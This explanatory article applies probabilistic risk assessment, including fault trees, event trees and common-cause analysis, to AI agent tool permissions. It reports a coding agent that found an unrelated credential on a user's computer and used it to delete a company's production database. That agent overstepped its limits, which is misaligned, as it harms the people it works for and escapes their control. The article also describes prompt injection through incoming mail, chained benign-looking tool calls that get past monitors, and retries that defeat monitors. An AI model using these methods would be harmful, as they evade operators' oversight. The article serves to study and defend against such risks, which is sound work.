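# Probabilistic risk assessment of AI agent tool access and permissions

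## Agent permissions and how probabilistic risk assessment works

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely a complex system is to cause a loss and how bad the loss would be. Analysts list the ways the system could go wrong and assign each a probability and a consequence. Engineers developed the method for machines such as nuclear reactors, whose worst accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency by counting them. It can also apply to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software, such as a mail client or a command line. Whoever deploys an agent chooses its configuration, which consists of the tools it can use, the rights each tool carries and the safeguards around them. A PRA estimates how often an agent with a given configuration would cause a specific loss, such as the leak of a confidential document. Operators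 can use these estimates to rank several configurations before choosing one.

### How a tool call travels

A language model produces only text. For it to send an email, a developer has to write a program (the application) that turns some of that text into action. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Function calling*, describes the steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools the model could call. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its parameters, such as "send mail" with a recipient, a subject and a body. The application runs the corresponding code and sends the output back to the model, which can then write its answer. An agent repeats this loop many times in one task, and the output of each call is added to what the model reads before it makes the next one.

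The model selects the tool, and the application runs it. Aalto University's course text *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* adds that the application inspects and validates the request before executing it. Most of the controls that matter for PRA apply between the request and its execution.

The most basic control is a permission, which is a right, enforced outside the model, to perform a kind of action on a kind of resource. For example, a mail server can enforce a permission by rejecting every address outside the company, whatever the model writes. A line in the agent's instructions telling it to write only to colleagues is not a permission, because the model may fail to follow it. Behind the permission check, an operator can add a monitor, which is software (often another language model) that inspects tool calls and can block them. The operator can also add an approval step, where the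 call waits until a person allows it. "Safeguard" is the general word for all of these, and it also covers measures such as backups that limit the damage afterwards.

The operator largely decides whether a person can approve an agent's actions. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them on its own. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call, and it prescribes no particular way of involving the user. Two products that comply with it can therefore give people very different amounts of control.

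The same permission can also allow both harmless and harmful actions. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read email. Depending on what it has just read, the agent might summarise meeting notes or pull out password-reset links.

### Attacks and honest mistakes

That dependence on what the agent reads makes prompt injection possible. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the agent reads, meant to make it serve an attacker. Suppose an outsider writes to a company whose assistant handles incoming mail, and the message includes a line asking the assistant to forward the latest contract to a certain address. The model receives its user's instructions and the outsider's text in one stream, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from other content. If the agent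 complies, the tool call looks much like the hundreds of legitimate emails it has sent before. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent keeps all its access when an attacker compromises it, and also when it hallucinates.

A hallucinating agent can send a contract to an outsider by mistake, for example by confusing two clients with similar names or attaching the wrong file. The company's loss may be identical to the loss from an attack, but the analyst has to estimate the two rates differently. The mistake rate depends on the agent and its ordinary work, so someone could in principle measure it by watching enough ordinary tasks. The attack rate also depends on attackers, who choose when to write, what to say and which weakness to aim at, so a frequency taken from last year's attacks may not hold for new attackers. PRA can put both kinds of event in the same model, but it should keep them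 as separate entries with separate rates.

### Three questions that define risk

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each scenario $s_i$ then comes with a probability $p_i$ and a measure of damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

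$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still uses nearly the same questions to explain risk to the public in its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*.

Kaplan and Garrick represent risk as a curve and reject the popular shorthand of probability times consequence. That product might be the same for an agent that leaks a lunch menu every week and one that leaks a merger plan once in thirty years, but few companies would consider the two equally risky. To build the curve, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities from the worst one downwards, which gives the probability of suffering at least a given level of damage. If an operator cares about only one kind of loss and treats every instance of it as equally bad, the curve reduces to a single probability. This makes configurations easier to compare,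 though real documents differ in how much harm their loss would do.

Critics of early reactor studies had complained that no finite list of scenarios can cover every possibility, so the real danger lies in whatever the analysts failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick accept that the method has this limit. They propose adding a category called "other" and asking what probability the evidence supports for it, including the evidence that nothing in that category has happened yet. They also argue that incompleteness cannot by itself favour one option over another, since an analysis of the alternative would be incomplete too. This second argument looks weaker for agent permissions than it did for power stations. An agent that can only send internal mail has fairly few ways to leak a document, but an agent with a command line can do almost anything the computer can do, so its "other" category is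 probably much larger. A ranking that leaves the category out will make the more powerful configuration look safer than it is.

The same paper also distinguishes frequency from probability, which matters for every numerical estimate. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, such as the share of malicious instructions that an agent follows. A probability measures the state of knowledge of someone who may be unsure what the frequency is. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that a shortage of data is no reason to avoid probability, because probability is the tool for handling that shortage. This is right, but a probability based on two tests and a hunch is only as reliable as that evidence.

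### What reactor safety taught about the method

The first full PRA, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), covered nuclear power plants. A team led by the MIT professor Norman Rasmussen spent three years on the study, which engineers often call WASH-1400. The team could not estimate the risk by counting accidents, because commercial reactors of the type it examined had run for about 200 reactor-years without a fuel melt. The study estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, an interval a hundred times longer than the whole operating record.

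The team used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The smallest such combinations are called minimal cut sets. From data on pumps, valves, and the errors of operators and maintenance crews, the team could estimate how often a whole system would fail even though no such system had ever failed. Operators of AI agents are in a similar position. Nobody has a long record of leaks under each possible configuration, but operators can test how often a monitor misses a harmful email.

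Earlier attempts had gone badly. *WASH-1400*, a history for the NRC (Bartel, 2016), describes a 1953 proposal by a statistician at the Hanford weapons reactors to treat a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions, each with its own probability. Within eight months his company found that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, the failure data came in the wrong form, and neither the statisticians nor the engineers knew both reactors and statistics. About a decade later a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-16}$ per year, a range of a factor of a hundred million. The regulator attributed the error to common-cause failures, in which several components fail together for a shared reason. Bartel's example is a pair of pumps that both break because someone maintained them incorrectly. Multiplying the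 two pumps' failure probabilities as though they were unrelated greatly underestimates the chance that both fail.

A PRA therefore needs three inputs: a list of scenarios, failure rates for the components, and knowledge of how the failures depend on one another. A failure rate here means the probability that a component fails per task or per demand, under stated conditions. Appendices to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* deal with the second and third of these. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, sets much the same requirements today, and expresses dependence through the basic rule for two events:

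$$p(A \text{ and } B) = p(A) \times p(B \text{ given } A)$$

If A is "the monitor misses a harmful email" and B is "the person at the approval step lets it through", the second factor is the person's failure rate on the harmful emails the monitor missed. These may well be the most plausible-looking ones, in which case the person will let through a larger share of them than of harmful emails in general.

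Three years after the reactor study was published, Bartel recounts, a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed its methods but found that it had understated its uncertainties and that its executive summary promised too much. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of that summary and cautioned against uncritical use of absolute risk figures. The Three Mile Island accident two months later involved a small loss of coolant and operator errors, both of which the study had identified as important contributors to meltdown risk, as the agency's historian notes in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). The study had been good at showing which accident sequences mattered, but its critics were right that the headline number deserved much less trust. This is mildly encouraging for anyone ranking configurations, since a ranking can still be correct despite errors that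 would make an absolute figure useless, at least if the errors affect every configuration about equally.

Shi and colleagues doubt that probabilistic risk assessment can work for agents, arguing that nobody can quantify an agent's risk beforehand. Their proof starts by assuming a perfect checker that decides, for any agent, whether it will ever break its permissions. Someone could then build an agent that simulates an arbitrary computer program and deletes everything if and only if that program stops. Checking this agent would show whether the program stops. Computer scientists have long known that no general procedure can determine that, so the checker cannot exist.

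The proof seems sound, but it does not rule out PRA, which estimates how often a particular agent fails on the tasks it actually receives. An approximate estimate does not require a verdict on every conceivable agent and input. The same paper proposes a numerical ratio of trust to risk as a test for allowing an action, which would itself need estimates of both. Its more practical argument is harder to dismiss. An agent's behaviour varies with what it reads, so a failure rate from one setting may not hold in another.

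### An office assistant in five configurations

In a hypothetical example of the method, a company runs an office assistant that reads incoming mail and confidential documents. The loss being assessed is a confidential document reaching an outsider. The company is considering five configurations, two of which include a shell, a command line through which the agent can run programs. With internet access, a shell gives the agent a second way to send any file it can read outside the company.

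| Configuration | Outgoing mail | Shell with internet access | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | To anyone | No | Monitor |
| B | To anyone | No | Monitor; a person approves outgoing mail |
| C | To anyone | Yes | Monitor |
| D | To anyone | Yes | Monitor; a person approves outgoing mail, but not shell commands |
| E | In-house addresses only | No | Address check outside the model |

The rates below are illustrative and describe no real product.

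| Event | Rate |
|---|---|
| A malicious instruction arrives in what the agent reads | 0.001 per task |
| The agent follows the instruction by mail | 0.05 per malicious instruction |
| The agent follows it by shell instead (C and D only) | 0.02 per malicious instruction |
| The monitor misses a harmful email | 0.2 |
| The monitor misses a harmful shell command | 0.5 |
| The approval step fails to stop a harmful email (B and D only) | 0.3 |
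| The agent mails a confidential document outside by mistake | 0.00001 per task |

"Instead" in the third row means that the agent uses one route or the other for a given instruction, never both. The 0.05 for mail is the same with and without a shell because the example assumes, for now, that gaining a new route doesn't make the agent use the old one less. It also assumes that the address check in E always works. The table omits the scenario in which an employee receives a document from the assistant in E and then forwards it to a friend at another firm, which belongs in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category.

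The table also gives no figure for how the monitor's misses relate to misses by the person at the approval step. The simplest starting assumption is that they are independent, so the person misses 30 percent of harmful emails whether or not the monitor has already missed them.

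## Fault trees: which combinations of permissions and failures cause a loss

Fault trees trace a loss back to its causes. Engineers at Bell Labs introduced them in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile, according to *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers. The NRC's manual, the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), followed a course the agency had offered its staff since 1975. Fault trees are only starting to reach agent security. Vukmirovic (2026), in the abstract of a talk for a security conference in November, proposes using them to decide which of an agent's many possible controls to build and test first.

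### Building one tree for all five configurations

The analyst first chooses the top event, the loss whose causes the tree will identify. For the office assistant, it is "a confidential document reaches an outsider". Each tree covers only one top event, a limitation noted in the UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS safety guidance, *Fault Tree Analysis*. If the company also worries that the assistant might delete files, it needs a second tree.

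The analyst then asks what could directly cause the top event, what could cause each of those causes, and so on, and joins these causes with gates. An OR gate's output occurs if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate's output occurs only if all of them do. A document can leave the company by mail or through the shell, so an OR gate sits directly below the top event. A leak by mail has an AND gate below it because it requires four things: the agent can mail outsiders, it sends a harmful email, the monitor misses the email, and no approval step stops it. The agent sends a harmful email if it makes a mistake, or if it receives a malicious instruction and follows it. The branches end in basic events, such as "the monitor misses a harmful email", which the analyst does not break down further.

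The tree represents permissions as house events, which the configuration sets to true or false. The example needs three: the agent can email outsiders, the agent has a shell, and the configuration has no approval step. The last is worded negatively so that "true" always means more exposure. The analyst can use one tree for all five configurations by changing the values of these events.

The whole tree fits on one line. Let $i$ be the arrival of a malicious instruction, $f$ and $g$ the agent following it by mail and by shell, $k$ a mistaken email, $u$ and $v$ the monitor missing a harmful email and a harmful shell command, and $a$ the approval step failing. The capitals $O$, $S$ and $N$ are the house events for outside mail, the shell and the missing approval step. With multiplication for AND and addition for OR, the top event is

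$$T = O\,(i f + k)\,u\,(N + a) + S\,i\,g\,v$$

The next step is to reduce this expression to its minimal cut sets, the combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event and contain no smaller combination that would be. In configuration C, all three house events are true. The bracket $(N + a)$ is then true whatever $a$ is, because a missing approval step stops nothing, and multiplying out the rest leaves three minimal cut sets:

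- A malicious instruction arrives, the agent follows it by mail, and the monitor misses the email ($ifu$).
- The agent mails a document outside by mistake, and the monitor misses the email ($ku$).
- A malicious instruction arrives, the agent follows it by shell, and the monitor misses the command ($igv$).

Configuration A has no shell, which removes the last of these. B and D have the approval step, so both mail cut sets also include $a$. E has no cut sets because both of its routes are closed.

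Including cut sets that are not minimal overstates the risk. In A, the combination $ifua$ also causes a leak, but it contains $ifu$ and so adds no new way to fail. Weglian (2026), in *Cut Set Analysis*, a tutorial for nuclear risk analysts, advises removing such redundant combinations whenever an analyst sets an event to true. Skipping this step for A would make its estimated risk 30 percent too high. Weglian also recommends checking the tree by reading its cut sets for single points of failure and unexpected asymmetries. D has such an asymmetry, since both of its mail cut sets include a failure of the approval step but its shell cut set does not.

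### Putting numbers on the cut sets

If the inputs to a gate are independent, the gate formulas are

$$P(\text{AND}) = \prod_j p_j \qquad\qquad P(\text{OR}) = 1 - \prod_j (1 - p_j)$$

The probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its events. Some of these probabilities are conditional. For example, the 0.05 rate for following an instruction by mail applies only once an instruction has arrived, so multiplying it by the arrival rate doesn't require assuming independence. Multiplying the monitor's miss rate by the approval step's miss rate, however, relies on the example's starting assumption that the two are independent.

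To combine the cut sets, analysts usually just add them up:

$$P(T) \approx \sum_j P(C_j)$$

This rare-event sum counts a task twice if two cut sets occur in it together, so it is accurate only when such overlaps are very unlikely. Weglian's rule is that the double counting is very small when failure probabilities are below 0.001, but can become significant when events with probabilities above 0.1 appear in many cut sets. The monitor's miss rate of 0.2 appears in both of A's cut sets, so the sum needs checking. Both occur in one task only if the agent follows a malicious instruction and makes an unrelated mistake, and the monitor misses harmful mail. The probability of this is 0.0000000001, less than a hundred-thousandth of A's total. The sum is accurate here because the other events are rare. If two cut sets each paired the monitor's 0.2 miss rate with a separate event of probability 0.5,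 the sum would be 0.2 but the true probability only 0.15.

With the illustrative rates, the results per task are as follows.

| Configuration | Attack by mail | Mistaken mail | Attack by shell | Total per task | Expected leaks in 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00001 | 0.000002 | – | 0.000012 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.000003 | 0.0000006 | – | 0.0000036 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.00001 | 0.000002 | 0.00001 | 0.000022 | 2.2 |
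| D | 0.000003 | 0.0000006 | 0.00001 | 0.0000136 | 1.36 |
| E | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The expected number of leaks is an average, so a value of 1.2 does not mean that a leak is certain. If tasks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 100,000 tasks is about 70 percent for A and 30 percent for B.

D is slightly riskier than A, even though a person approves every outgoing email in D and nobody does in A. The approval step cuts the risk from mail by 70 percent, but the unapproved shell adds more risk than the approval step removes, and it accounts for about three quarters of D's total. Importance measures are a more systematic way of attributing risk to individual events. On these numbers, a company that introduced the shell and the approval step together would slightly increase its risk.

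Some analysts judge cut sets by their size when they have no rates. The ASEMS rule of thumb for major hazards is that cut sets of one or two events need more safeguards, those of five or more probably have enough, and those in between may need a closer look. In A, this rule would call for more safeguards against the mistaken email, whose cut set has two events, although the attack by mail, which has three, is five times as likely. ASEMS adds that the quality of the safeguards matters as well as their number. Counting safeguards seems particularly unreliable for agents, where a single safeguard might miss a fifth or a half of what it should catch.

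In a tree made only of AND and OR gates, granting a permission can never reduce the calculated risk. Ruijters and Stoelinga call such trees coherent, meaning that if a set of failures causes the top event, adding more failures can't prevent it. The house events work the same way, so C could not have come out safer than A at any values of the other rates, as long as both used the same values. This result follows from how the analyst built the tree and is not evidence about how agents behave.

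E's calculated risk of zero assumes that its address check never fails. A real check could fail if, for instance, the list of in-house addresses includes a mailing list with outside subscribers. If the check lets through a fraction $q$ of harmful emails, E's risk per task is $0.00006\,q$, because E has no monitor behind the check. This equals B's risk at $q = 0.06$, so E stays the safest of the five as long as its check stops more than 94 percent of harmful outgoing emails. Ordinary code that compares an address with a list should easily meet this threshold. The calculated risk also covers only leaks as defined by this top event, which excludes a salary list sent to the wrong colleague even though that email would pass the address check.

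### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two well-known rules for agent permissions describe cut sets without using the term. One comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), he warns users never to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch the data and send it out.

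In a fault tree, Willison's three capabilities are house events under the same AND gate. If any one of them is false, the cut set for data theft disappears, and the analyst doesn't need to estimate how often the model follows malicious instructions. All five configurations of the office assistant have the first two capabilities, since the assistant reads confidential documents and incoming mail. A to D also have the third, but E does not, because it restricts where mail can go.

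The rule does not count monitors as a safeguard. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, because in web security 95 percent is "very much a failing grade". In the fault tree, a monitor that misses 5 percent of attacks leaves the cut set in place and multiplies its probability by 0.05, whereas removing a capability deletes the cut set. That twentyfold reduction is well worth having if the rate of attack is fixed, but it is worth much less if attackers can keep trying until something gets through, which is presumably Willison's concern. He lists past exploits of products from Microsoft, Google, Slack and others, and reports that the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave, which offers some support for deleting cut sets.

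Counting tools isn't enough to apply the trifecta, because one tool can supply all three capabilities. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub. The connector could read public posts written by anyone, open private code and publish changes. He also defines the third capability very broadly, to include anything that can request a web page or load an image, and even a link that a user might click. By that definition, E's trifecta isn't completely broken, because an in-house email could contain a link that sends information out when a colleague clicks on it. The example tree omits this event, which is another reason its result for E is zero.

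Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change state or communicate externally. The rule is wider than the trifecta because including "change state" covers losses such as deleted files and unwanted payments as well as leaks. An agent that needs all three properties should not run autonomously and requires at least some supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

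Meta's rule thus permits two different changes to the tree. Removing a property deletes the cut set, while adding supervision only adds one more event to it, the failure of that supervision. Both E and B could satisfy the rule, but at the illustrative rates E has no modelled leaks and B has 0.36 per 100,000 tasks. Meta acknowledges that a compliant design can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

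D has all three properties, so the rule, read properly, requires supervision of its shell as well as its mail. A hurried reviewer might see that a person approves the mail and conclude that D complies. The fault tree makes the missing shell supervision hard to overlook, because supervision has to appear in every cut set that the three properties make possible.

The rule also doesn't cover honest mistakes, which Meta lists as a limitation. The mistaken-mail cut set contains no untrustworthy input, so if the assistant in A read only trusted material, it would have no attack cut set but would still leak about 0.2 documents per 100,000 tasks. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram as labelling every overlap of two properties "Safe", which is a stronger claim than Meta makes in its text.

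### Order, loops and harmless tools

In an ordinary, or static, fault tree, a cut set doesn't record the order of events. One of Meta's examples shows why this is a weakness. An agent may start a session on the open internet without private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. All three properties hold at some point in the session, so a static tree would keep the cut set. But the agent cannot send the private data out, because it can no longer communicate by the time it gains access. If the agent opened the internal systems first and went online afterwards, the same three properties would allow a leak.

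Order matters in the same way for individual tool calls. In an example from *ToolGuardian* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool use against written policies, the policy permits a database tool and a GitHub project-management tool on their own but blocks their use in sequence when database records would flow into an update on an outside server. Engineers developed dynamic fault trees for a similar problem in computers with spare parts, where it matters which component breaks first. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, explain how to convert these trees into Markov models, which follow a system from one state to the next. An analyst could do this for an agent, but would need a rate for every transition, far more than the seven in the example.

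Loops are another difficulty, because agents work in loops and a fault tree by definition has no cycles. Stamatelatos and colleagues include instructions for cutting feedback loops before analysing a system. If a monitor blocks an email and the application reports the block to the model, the model may reword the email and try again. A practical solution is to unroll the loop and replace a single miss with "the monitor misses at least one of $n$ attempts". If each miss has probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of this event is $1 - (1 - p)^n$. With the example's miss rate of 0.2, three attempts give 0.49, which would raise A's expected leaks in 100,000 tasks from 1.2 to 2.9. An analyst who applies a miss rate measured on single emails to an agent that retries will therefore underestimate the risk.

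The largest gap probably comes from combinations of tools that are harmless on their own. Stamatelatos and colleagues warned that several likely and nearly benign events can combine into a severe accident, and that such combinations are often worse for safety than rare single disasters. Recent experiments suggest that this applies to agents. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) generated 483 attacks, each a chain of two to six tool calls in which every call except the last looked benign. In one, an agent compresses an important document, deletes the original as a duplicate, and later clears out old archives, which destroys the only remaining copy. The attacks succeeded 91.2 percent of the time on average across eight models.

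That figure should be discounted somewhat because the models were older ones, such as GPT-4.1, and another language model judged the results. The attackers also addressed the agent as its user, with an invented history of earlier cooperation. On a subset of 390 cases, the final harmful request worked 95.1 percent of the time with the preceding chain and 72.8 percent without it, so the chain added only about 22 percentage points. When Li and colleagues moved to 32 tasks with real tools and an attacker who could not see the environment in advance, success fell to 35.5 percent, still well above the 12.5 percent achieved without prepared chains.

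In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show more clearly what chaining contributes by testing several kinds of extended attack on newer models. Attackers who tried to talk Claude 4.5 Sonnet into an entire malicious task succeeded 27.2 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent when they chained individually benign tool calls to complete the task. Chaining succeeded 94.6 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and 95.9 percent against Gemini 3 Flash. The problem persists in models from 2026. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) reports unwanted actions in 512 of 690 attempts (74.2 percent) using chains of skills, which are packaged instructions that extend what an agent can do. On GPT-5.4, attempts to transfer data outside succeeded 86.7 percent of the time, while the agent's score on its legitimate task fell only from 77.7 to 76.5 percent, so an operator who monitored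 only task performance would have noticed almost no change.

These percentages can't replace the 0.05 in the example because every trial was an attack, and because the attacker in both *STAC* and the chaining tests by Jiang and colleagues had a user's access. The office assistant's attacker can only send it mail. The results still show that checking the safety of one call at a time is a poor way to predict what a sequence of calls will do.

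A fault tree can represent any harmful chain of calls with an AND gate, provided the analyst thinks of the chain. But 20 tools allow 160,000 possible sequences of four calls, and nobody will review them all. It seems more practical to build the tree around the movement of data, with an event such as "confidential material reaches a tool that can send it outside", whatever tools it passes through on the way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that least privilege (giving a program only the access it needs) has to apply to whole workflows and to the information derived in them.

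Derived information can cause harm even without an attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies ordinary requests where no single tool result reveals a secret but several together do, so those results form a minimal cut set with at least two members. In its example, an assistant preparing an expense report combines a restaurant bill, a calendar entry, a recruiter's contact card and a search about non-compete clauses, then tells the user's manager that the user may be looking for another job. Across 1,000 synthetic cases and six models, the agents disclosed the secret 88.6 percent of the time. The rate rose from 78.7 percent when it took two results to infer the secret to 93.4 percent when it took five. Every case was built so that a disclosure was possible, so these rates don't estimate how common the problem is in real use. The address check in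 E would not prevent the disclosure in the example, because the manager is a colleague, and the company would need another tree with a different top event to count it as a loss.

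## Event trees: which safeguards hold after a harmful tool call

An event tree separates the ways a harmful tool call can end, depending on which safeguards work afterwards. If an agent deletes a company's database, the company may lose an afternoon or all its records, usually depending on its backups. A fault tree doesn't separate these outcomes, because it treats a loss as something that either happens or doesn't.

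Jackson, Raman and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that an analyst builds an event tree by starting with an initiating event, such as a harmful tool call, and listing the safeguards in the order they act. The tree splits at each safeguard into a branch where it works and a branch where it fails. Every path leads to an end state, which is an outcome with a particular consequence, and the probability of the path is the product of the probabilities along it. Each path gives one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets of scenario, probability and damage.

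The probability at each branch is conditional on everything earlier in the path, so if an approval step follows a monitor, its failure rate is the fraction it approves of the harmful calls that the monitor let through.

### A destructive database command

Suppose a different agent maintains a company's database. The rates are again illustrative. The agent issues a destructive command in 0.0001 of tasks. A person then has to confirm the command, and this step fails to stop it with probability 0.3. If the command runs, the company tries to restore the data from a backup, and the restoration fails with probability 0.05.

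| Confirmation | Restoring | End state | Probability per task | Expected in 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the command | Not needed | No damage | 0.00007 | 7 |
| Fails | Works | Recoverable outage | 0.0000285 | 2.85 |
| Fails | Fails | Permanent loss | 0.0000015 | 0.15 |

Improving the confirmation step would reduce outages and permanent losses in the same proportion. Better backups would only turn some permanent losses into outages, though that may be more valuable if the company could survive an outage but not the loss of its data.

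Permissions can remove end states from the tree or change their probabilities. The agent acts on the database through a credential, a digital key that carries certain rights. If the credential carries no right to delete, the database refuses the command and both harmful end states disappear, as long as the agent can't get another credential. If the credential covers both the database and its backups, the same command may destroy both. If restoring then fails half the time, permanent losses rise tenfold, from 0.0000015 to 0.000015 per task, while recoverable outages fall from 0.0000285 to 0.000015. The total is still three incidents in 100,000 tasks. A company that only counted incidents would see no difference between this credential and one that covers the database alone, and might even conclude from the fall in recoverable outages that the broader one was safer.

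### The PocketOS deletion

A real incident at PocketOS, a start-up whose software runs car rental businesses, came close to the worse version of this example. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the incident to 24 April 2026. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent found a credential on the user's computer and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company's cloud host. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the credential was meant for managing web domains, and that the latest backup he could recover was three months old.

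There was no safeguard between the command and the deletion. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the company's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API, the interface that other programs use, carried them out immediately. The credential also gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered credentials with narrower access, but Abdelwahab admits that its setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

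At first, restoring the data also seemed to have failed. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports Crane's statement that the backups sat on the same volume (a unit of cloud storage) as the live data, so one command wiped both. Abdelwahab says the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Railway eventually restored the data itself, although its first messages had indicated that it couldn't. In the event tree, the outcome is therefore a long but recoverable outage rather than a permanent loss.

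Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and now delays the deletion of backups too. Abdelwahab also promotes a newer connection for AI tools, saying that its fixed set of tools means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because the attackers in *STAC* often caused harm through chains of ordinary tools. Crane and Railway each had reasons to stress the other's mistakes, but they agree that the credential was too broad and that the API deleted data without delay. One incident isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but it is useful for checking an event tree because it shows that a safeguard can exist on one route to an action and be missing on another.

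### Joining the two trees in a bow-tie

A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at the harmful event, which sits in the middle like the knot of a bow tie. The fault tree on the left shows what could cause the event, and the event tree on the right shows what could follow. The harmful event is both the fault tree's top event and the event tree's initiating event, so the analyst uses the probability calculated from the fault tree as the starting value for the event tree.

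For the office assistant, the middle event could be "the agent sends a harmful email". The causes on the left are an instruction that the agent carries out by email, at 0.00005 per task, and an honest mistake, at 0.00001. The event tree starts from their sum, 0.00006. In configuration B, the monitor misses 0.2 of these emails and the approval step fails to stop 0.3 of those, which gives 0.0000036 leaks per task, the same result as the full fault tree. When only one kind of loss matters, the choice between the methods is mostly a matter of convenience, but the bow-tie makes it easier to see whether a safeguard prevents the harmful event or limits the damage afterwards.

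A bow-tie diagram can mislead when the same condition affects both sides. At PocketOS, the broad credential belonged on the left because it let the agent delete the database, and on the right because it let the same command reach the backups. Suppose that in the database example, the agent could delete data only if it had found such a credential. The backups might fail only 5 percent of the time in general, but they would fail half the time after a deletion, because every deletion would involve the credential. An analyst who calculated the two sides separately and used the general rate would underestimate permanent losses by a factor of ten. To avoid this, the analyst can calculate the whole bow-tie twice, once with the broad credential and once without, and weight the results by how likely each case is.

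### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Safeguards can also share causes of failure with one another, like the two badly maintained pumps in Bartel's example. Shared causes weaken defence in depth, the use of several safeguards against the same danger. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this approach as popular among AI developers and safety researchers.

Engineers most often measure dependence with the beta factor, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) attributes to Fleming and describes as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, on the safety of electronic systems. The model divides each component's failures into those that happen independently and those from common causes that make the whole group fail. The beta factor, $\beta$, is the common-cause share. For two monitors that each miss a harmful call with probability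 $q$, the chance that both miss it is approximately

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^2$$

If two monitors each miss 0.2 of harmful emails and their misses are independent, $\beta$ is zero and both miss 0.04 of them. If half of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, $\beta$ is 0.5. The shared causes then account for 0.1, and the remaining misses coincide with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for a total of 0.11. The second monitor therefore cuts the miss rate by almost half, although the company might have expected a cut of four fifths.

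This could change which configuration the company prefers. Adding a second monitor to A would reduce its expected leaks in 100,000 tasks from 1.2 to 0.24 if the monitors were independent, compared with 0.36 for B, which has a monitor and an approval step. If $\beta$ were 0.5, A would have 0.66 expected leaks with two monitors. Adding the second monitor leads to fewer leaks than adding the approval step only if $\beta$ is below about 0.16, assuming that the approver misses 0.3 of the emails that reach them.

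Dependence matters even more when the safeguards are good. Two components that each fail 1 percent of the time would fail together once in 10,000 demands if they were independent, but with $\beta$ at 0.1 they fail together about 11 times as often. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives 1 to 10 percent as the usual range of $\beta$ for well-designed redundant equipment, with higher values where components share their design, environment or maintenance. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, recommends protection channels that rely on different measurements and technologies. For instance, a detector's cooling failure might show up in flow, pressure or temperature. The counterpart for agents would be to combine a language model that reads an email with ordinary code that checks its address, rather than with another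 language model.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this comparison on 560 agent actions that safeguards should have blocked. The safeguards were a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text, and language models acting as judges. Two judges from the same vendor each missed 10.5 percent of the actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1 percent of cases, but this happened in 5.2 percent. A $\beta$ of about 0.46 reproduces this result, which is far above the range for well-designed equipment and close to the one half in the example.

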